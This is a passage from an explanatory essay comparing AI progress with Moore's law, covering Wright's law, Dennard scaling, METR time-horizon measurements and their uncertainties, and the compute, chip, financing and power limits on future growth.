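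Computing power is still growing for now. Kwa estimates that it is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6, each year, even if AI adds nothing to labour. If compute grew eightfold over two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as fast, AI research would go 5.1 times as fast. The extra compute would contribute a factor of 2.5 and the faster labour a factor of 2, so more than half of the speed-up, on a logarithmic scale, would depend on companies continuing to buy chips.

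## How far the expectation resembles Moore's law

Moore's law held for roughly half a century, and people who planned around it mostly did well, though sceptics cite it as a warning. If AI progress closely resembled it, "it will just get better" would be a fairly good bet for some time. Judging the comparison requires knowing what Moore's law predicted, why it held and which parts of it failed first.

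### What Moore predicted

An integrated circuit puts transistors and other components on a single piece of silicon. Gordon Moore, director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote an article about integrated circuits in *Electronics* magazine in April 1965. Laboratories could then fit about 60 components on a chip, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015), and the number had roughly doubled every year since 1959. Six doublings from a single component give 2⁶ = 64. Moore assumed ten more doublings, which give 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975. He later said he had "blindly extrapolated" the trend.

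The prediction was about cost as much as the number of components on a chip. Adding components spreads the expense of processing and packaging the chip over more of them, so each becomes cheaper. But a more complicated chip is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins it. Each year's technology therefore has a best number of components per chip, at which each component costs least. Moore expected this number to keep doubling. The passage in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed (Gordon E. Moore)* includes the phrase "the complexity for minimum component costs". The summary at the head of Moore's article, reprinted in the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), uses the phrase "economics may dictate" about chips with 65,000 components.

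Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, examined why the forecast had come true. The Computer History Museum's *1965* lists the causes he named as better photolithography (printing circuit patterns with light), larger wafers, better manufacturing processes and "circuit and device cleverness". Moore (1975) thought that cleverness could increase density by at most another factor of four. With that cause nearly used up, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the count by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by only 32.

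People often use "Moore's law" for three different trends: in the number of transistors, in their price and in the speed of computers. Intel's *Press Kit* defines it as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Doubling the transistors on a chip halves the price of each if the chip costs the same, but leaves it unchanged if the chip costs twice as much. The definition does not mention speed. In a passage quoted by WikiChip, Moore himself reported separately on complexity, cost per function and system performance.

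### Why the trend lasted

It took many inventions to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling for decades. Engineers found finer ways to print patterns, purer materials, better insulators and new transistor shapes, and when one kind of improvement ran out, they were already working on others. The algorithms in the earlier sections improved in the same way, with dozens of changes of a few per cent each multiplying to a large gain.

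Chipmakers also had a shared schedule. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, design software and factories from many separate companies, and none of them wants to be ready years before the others. Moore's law gave them a date to aim for. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps based on it, which set out the improvements each generation would need and the problems nobody had solved. A company that fell behind could expect its competitors to stay on schedule. The Computer History Museum's *2015* describes the prediction as self-fulfilling.

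Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports from the working paper that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year. To keep the same pace, the industry therefore had to employ about 7% more researchers each year, or twice as many every ten years.

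Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a reply to the study, argues that this is not surprising. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling added vastly more density than the first. On this view, nobody should have expected exponential growth by default, and it is remarkable that the industry achieved it at all.

The figures also allow a comparison with AI in terms of the returns to research, *r*, the number of doublings in performance that come from each doubling of research effort. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times in the four decades or so that the figures cover. An 18-fold rise in researchers is 4.2 doublings, so

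r ≈ 21/4.2 = 5

and each doubling of density took only about 15% more researchers than the last. Published estimates for AI software are around 1, at which each doubling of efficiency takes twice the effort of the one before. So ideas seem to be getting harder to find much faster in AI than they did in chips.

However, the size of that difference depends on the unit. Density doubles when transistor width shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. Counting halvings of width instead of doublings of density gives half as many steps from the same research, and an *r* of 2.5. The chip industry also never came close to the feedback loop that forecasters discuss for AI. Faster computers helped engineers design faster ones, but the industry still had to hire the extra researchers.

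### Progress with time and progress with experience

Moore's law relates progress to the calendar. Theodore Wright had proposed a different relation in 1936, from the costs of building aircraft. Workers learned the manufacturing process and got better tools, so each aircraft took less labour than the one before. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only better manufacturing of a fixed design. Later researchers applied the idea to technologies in general. In its usual form, Wright's law is

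cost = a × X^(−w)

where X is the total number of units ever produced. If w is 0.32, every doubling of that total cuts the cost by 20%.

The two laws are hard to tell apart as long as production grows exponentially. If X grows as e^(gt), the cost falls as e^(−wgt), an exponential decline over time, as in Moore's law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also says that the two are not necessarily incompatible.

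The predictions of Wright's law and Moore's law differ once annual production stops growing. Suppose an industry has made 100 million units and makes 40 million more each year. The total doubles after two and a half years, but the next doubling takes five years and the one after that takes ten. The fall in cost therefore slows sharply under Wright's law, but continues at the same rate under Moore's law.

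Tests on past data only slightly favour Wright's law over Moore's law. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes a 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues, which concluded that Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Another test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, with Wright's law only slightly ahead.

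This matters for AI because the sceptical conclusion is essentially Wright's law with different inputs. Sceptics hold that capability grows with chips, money and data, and has risen steadily over time only because those inputs have. Seven or ten years of smooth progress cannot refute this view, since a steady rise in the inputs would produce the same curve. The best test would be a period in which the inputs stopped growing, which AI has not had.

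### What slowed first

The first part of the bargain to fail was speed. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a regularity known as Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where capacitance measures how much charge it takes to switch the transistor. Suppose engineers make everything 1.4 times smaller. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, and they can lower the voltage by the same factor and raise the frequency by it. Power per transistor then changes by

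(1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4 ≈ 1/2

Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, and together they use the same power as before while running 1.4 times as fast.

The voltage could not keep falling, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. With the voltage fixed, the three factors become (1/1.4) × 1 × 1.4 = 1, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Twice as many transistors at the higher frequency therefore use twice the power and produce twice the heat in the same area. Manufacturers stopped raising the frequency much and used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which speeds up a program only if programmers can divide its work among them.

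Growth in the transistor count itself slowed later. MIT Technology Review's *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (2017) reported that Intel was taking longer to introduce each new generation of chips and that neither Moore's law nor Dennard scaling still held. Yet performance on AI work kept improving. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications that can run in parallel, so a graphics processor can make use of thousands of extra arithmetic units without a higher clock frequency. Designers could also specialise chips for this work, which they could not do for general-purpose processors. Doug Burger, an engineer at Microsoft, expected "decades of scaling left in AI" and cited the cockroach, whose brain uses very little energy to do things that robots of the time could not.

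Whether AI relies on Moore's law depends on how the law is defined. AI still depends on cheaper arithmetic, but it has depended much less on faster transistors. Since the mid-2000s, it has benefited from the kind of chip that programmers find hardest to use for other software.

### Comparing the two records

| Feature | Moore's law | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Transistors on a chip | Benchmark indexes and time horizons, which depend on the choice of tasks |
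| Rate | Doubling every year until 1975, then about every two years | Several changes of pace within ten years |
| Contributions | Many small improvements in printing, materials and design | Many small improvements and a few very large ones |
| Growing inputs | About 7% more researchers a year | About five times as much training compute a year |
| Coordination | Public roadmaps | Mostly secret methods, with investors watching the same charts |
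| Physical limits | Heat and the size of atoms | The same limits on chips, and the supply of electricity |
| What users get | Cheaper computing, and faster programs until the mid-2000s | New abilities that arrive unevenly and often fail |

AI resembles Moore's law most in how small contributions accumulate and least in how fast its inputs grow. Researchers and training compute are different inputs, so the two numbers in the table are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them is so wide that this hardly matters. An industry can hire 7% more people every year for a working lifetime, but nobody can multiply a training budget by 3.5 every year for that long.

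Coordination also works differently in AI. AI companies hide their methods from one another, and chipmakers and power companies have no public roadmap of what the next model will need. But expectations are still partly self-fulfilling, because investors who believe in the trend pay for the chips that continue it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, presume that the best-known chart of AI progress has persuaded many people of future returns on AI investment. Investor confidence is a weaker support than a roadmap, because investors could lose it and withdraw their money long before engineers ran out of ideas.

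Inputs and results are also related differently. Moore's law measures progress by the number of transistors itself, whereas in AI the input is compute and the most direct result is a lower loss. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 used earlier, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by only 11%. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods don't improve, the reducible loss falls by less than 8% a year. It takes 8.6 years to halve, by which time compute has grown about a millionfold. Over the same period, a doubling every two years gives twenty times as many transistors. If methods also become three times as efficient every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the loss halves in about five years.

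Exponential increases in inputs therefore produce only modest reductions in loss. But a small reduction in loss can turn a program that never works into one that usually does, so loss alone does not show how much users gain. AI forecasters lacked a measure of ability as easy to read as a count of transistors.

### The time horizon

METR's time horizon is the measure that most resembles Moore's law. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks. The shortest, choosing which of four files is a script, takes a person three seconds, and the longest, making a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster, takes eight hours. They paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks and timed more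 than 800 attempts. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the models in between lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). Horizons seemed to rise faster among the models of 2024 and early 2025, perhaps doubling every four months.

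Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The three rates look very different over a year:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors since 1975 | 24 months | 1.4× |
| Time horizon, as reported in March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| Time horizon, as reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

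So progress has sped up, whereas Moore's first revision of his law lowered the expected rate. But the acceleration may be confined to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI points out that the three measures on which it found acceleration mostly concern programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have trained their models hardest.

The March 2025 trend can now be checked against newer models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised the best horizon to about eight hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months would have raised it to about 38. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, describes the latest models as able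 to finish tasks that take about a working week. The long-run trend, which used all the data, was therefore too low by a factor of three or more, while the faster trend, which relied on the last few points, was roughly right.

In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24, with an 80th percentile of 40. Within two months Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours reported in November was close to the original guess, though the two are not strictly comparable because METR had changed the tasks. Part of the alarm in March may have come from a noisy measurement, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

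### Measuring long tasks

The intervals are that wide because few tasks are hard enough for the best models. When METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. By May, METR was warning on its current results page that it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

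Unlike a count of transistors, both the individual scores and the trend depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared the two collections on models released since 2023 and found a doubling time of 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of a late 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

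Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, but the slope of the line stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several kinds of uncertainty about the human times. Horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

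An error that grows with the length of the task would distort the measured doubling time. Suppose METR's times are right for one-hour tasks but twice the real time for ten-hour tasks and four times the real time for hundred-hour tasks. Measured horizons would then grow 1.3 times as fast as real ones on a logarithmic scale, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a real one of 4.7 months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would occur if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

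Nguyen and Fithian raised a more basic doubt about whether multiplying a task's length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. They estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI from which of 26 models had succeeded at it, and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

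They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their own estimates of ability, which do not use human time as a scale, produced a curve almost identical to METR's after rescaling. Their concern is with future measurements, because it would be difficult to build a benchmark with tasks much longer than the present maximum of 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate. If hundred-hour tasks turn out to be little harder than thirty-hour ones, horizons will rise sharply without much improvement in the models. If they are much harder, the curve will flatten even though research continues as before.

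A horizon is also harder for a user to interpret than the price of a transistor. A 50% success rate is too low for most work, and Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that if horizons double every seven months, a model can do with 80% success what its predecessor from 14 months earlier did with 50%. If they doubled every 3.6 months, that delay would be a little over seven months.

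METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. They come with complete instructions, a program scores the result, and the people timed on them knew nothing about the project beforehand. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' success was in line with the contractors' times rather than the staff's. A ten-hour horizon may therefore correspond to one or two hours of work for someone who knows the project well.

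*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. An extrapolation for September 2026 gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, so much of the larger gap comes from comparing the best models available with the ones the two companies had measured. Measurement may explain some of the remaining gap, because the extrapolation converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons and some of the work that employees give a model may be impossible. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large for measurement alone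 to explain. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, though four months is a short record.

METR's November update reached a similar result. It included tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. No one has measured a doubling time for such work, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends there to remain hard to establish.

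### When to extrapolate

How far ahead can anyone reasonably extend a trend? Farmer and Lafond worked out an answer in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) and applied it to 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of performance as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by a fixed average amount, plus or minus a random shock that never wears off. A forecaster can be wrong in two ways. New shocks will push the trend off course, and the average estimated from past years may itself be wrong. If shocks have standard deviation K and are independent, and the forecaster has *m* years of data and looks *t* years ahead, the standard deviation of the error is

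K × √(t + t²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks. The second comes from the error in the average and grows as the square of *t*, so it is larger than the first once *t* exceeds *m*.

A standard deviation of 0.8 doublings in the yearly growth of time horizons is a guess, but it fits a trend that has gone from under two doublings a year to more than three. With that value and seven years of data, a typical forecast would be off by a factor of 1.8 one year ahead, 5 five years ahead, and 15 ten years ahead. If only the last two years are relevant because the earlier ones belong to a different regime, the five-year error rises to a factor of 10.

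By this reasoning, the data support extending the time-horizon trend by a year. From a horizon of 27 to 40 hours, reaching 167 hours, a month of full-time work, takes only two or three doublings, or seven to ten months at the current pace. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected that milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extending the trend to 2035 has little support from the data. Transistor counts justified bolder forecasts because the record was longer and the yearly shocks were smaller.

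The formula allows for random shocks but not for a cause of growth running out. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and METR notes that fitting one to early data can put the ceiling almost anywhere. If the time horizon followed the usual S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, then at 27 hours it would be less than 3% below a pure exponential. That gap is far too small to detect when the estimates have errors of a factor of two or more. METR sees no sign of slowing, but this doesn't rule out such a ceiling.

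The forecast also depends on whether one extrapolates the speed of progress or its acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress was about twice as fast as before. Extrapolating the new speed gives steady exponential growth, while extrapolating the acceleration gives what Cotra calls the naive forecast of superintelligence within a year. The data behind the acceleration cover about a year, so by the random-walk reasoning, the acceleration deserves much less confidence than the speed.

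Moore's 1975 forecast was better than any curve fit. The points on his graph still showed a doubling every year, but he predicted a slowdown by splitting the trend into its causes and asking which of them would run out. He could do this because he knew how engineers packed components together.

### Predictions of a plateau and the inputs ahead

People have predicted a slowdown in AI several times. Lohn and Musser were right in 2022 that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but it still grew about fivefold a year. Those who thought pretraining had stalled were partly right about OpenAI until 2026, but capabilities still rose through reinforcement learning. The same thing happened with chips when clock speeds stopped rising and graphics processors took over the heavy arithmetic.

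In each case the forecasters were right that one source of progress was weakening, but wrong to assume that nothing would replace it. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of a plateau that name only one bottleneck. It is weaker evidence that progress will continue, because the trends that did end had also outlasted earlier predictions of their end. Reinforcement learning was available as a replacement when pretraining slowed, but nobody can show that another will be available next time.

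One can apply Moore's method to training compute with the figures already given for 2026. Each row of the table removes another source of growth:

| What happens | Growth in training compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 5× | 5 months |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 7 months |
| Compute grows only as fast as sales of AI chips | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Spending stops growing, and only chips improve | 1.5× | 21 months |

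The first of these limits is likely to slow growth around 2027. The next is the supply of chips. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of the world's chips that the run needs doubles every year. A run that needs 3% of them today would need 96% after five years, leaving almost none for other companies or for serving customers. As the last row shows, if budgets froze, training compute would double every 21 months, very near the rate that Moore predicted for transistors in 1975.

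Money may run short before chips do. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost $43 billion in three years and $525 billion in five. Only companies that expect enormous revenue could pay for that, and only if lenders and shareholders agree with them. Epoch AI asked in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter in May 2026 whether a shortage of computing power was coming, and in August whether financing would hold back Anthropic's supply.

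The number of chips gives a rough estimate of the power a training run needs. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Doing that in five months would take about 96,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run needs about 135 megawatts. If compute grows fivefold a year in runs of the same length, and chips do 40% more arithmetic per watt each year, power grows about 3.6-fold a year. It passes 6 gigawatts after three years, about the output of six large nuclear reactors, and reaches nearly 80 after five, roughly a sixth of average electricity use in the United States. Companies can spread a run over several sites, but they cannot build power stations and lines nearly that fast.

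Text has more substitutes than any other input, because developers can partly make up for a shortage with synthetic data, at least in mathematics and code.

None of these limits would stop progress, because software is improving too. If budgets froze, chips and software could still improve. At the low estimate of software progress, a 1.6-fold efficiency gain each year, growth in effective compute would fall from 8-fold to 2.4-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is 42% of the present pace. At Anson Ho's best guess, a tenfold gain each year, it would fall from 50-fold to 15-fold, or 69% of the present pace. Both percentages are somewhat too high, because researchers also need chips for experiments and would find software improvements more slowly without new ones.

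If other developers can also stay at the frontier with training runs as small as most of Anthropic's in 2026, the limits on a single run will matter less than the total supply of chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.
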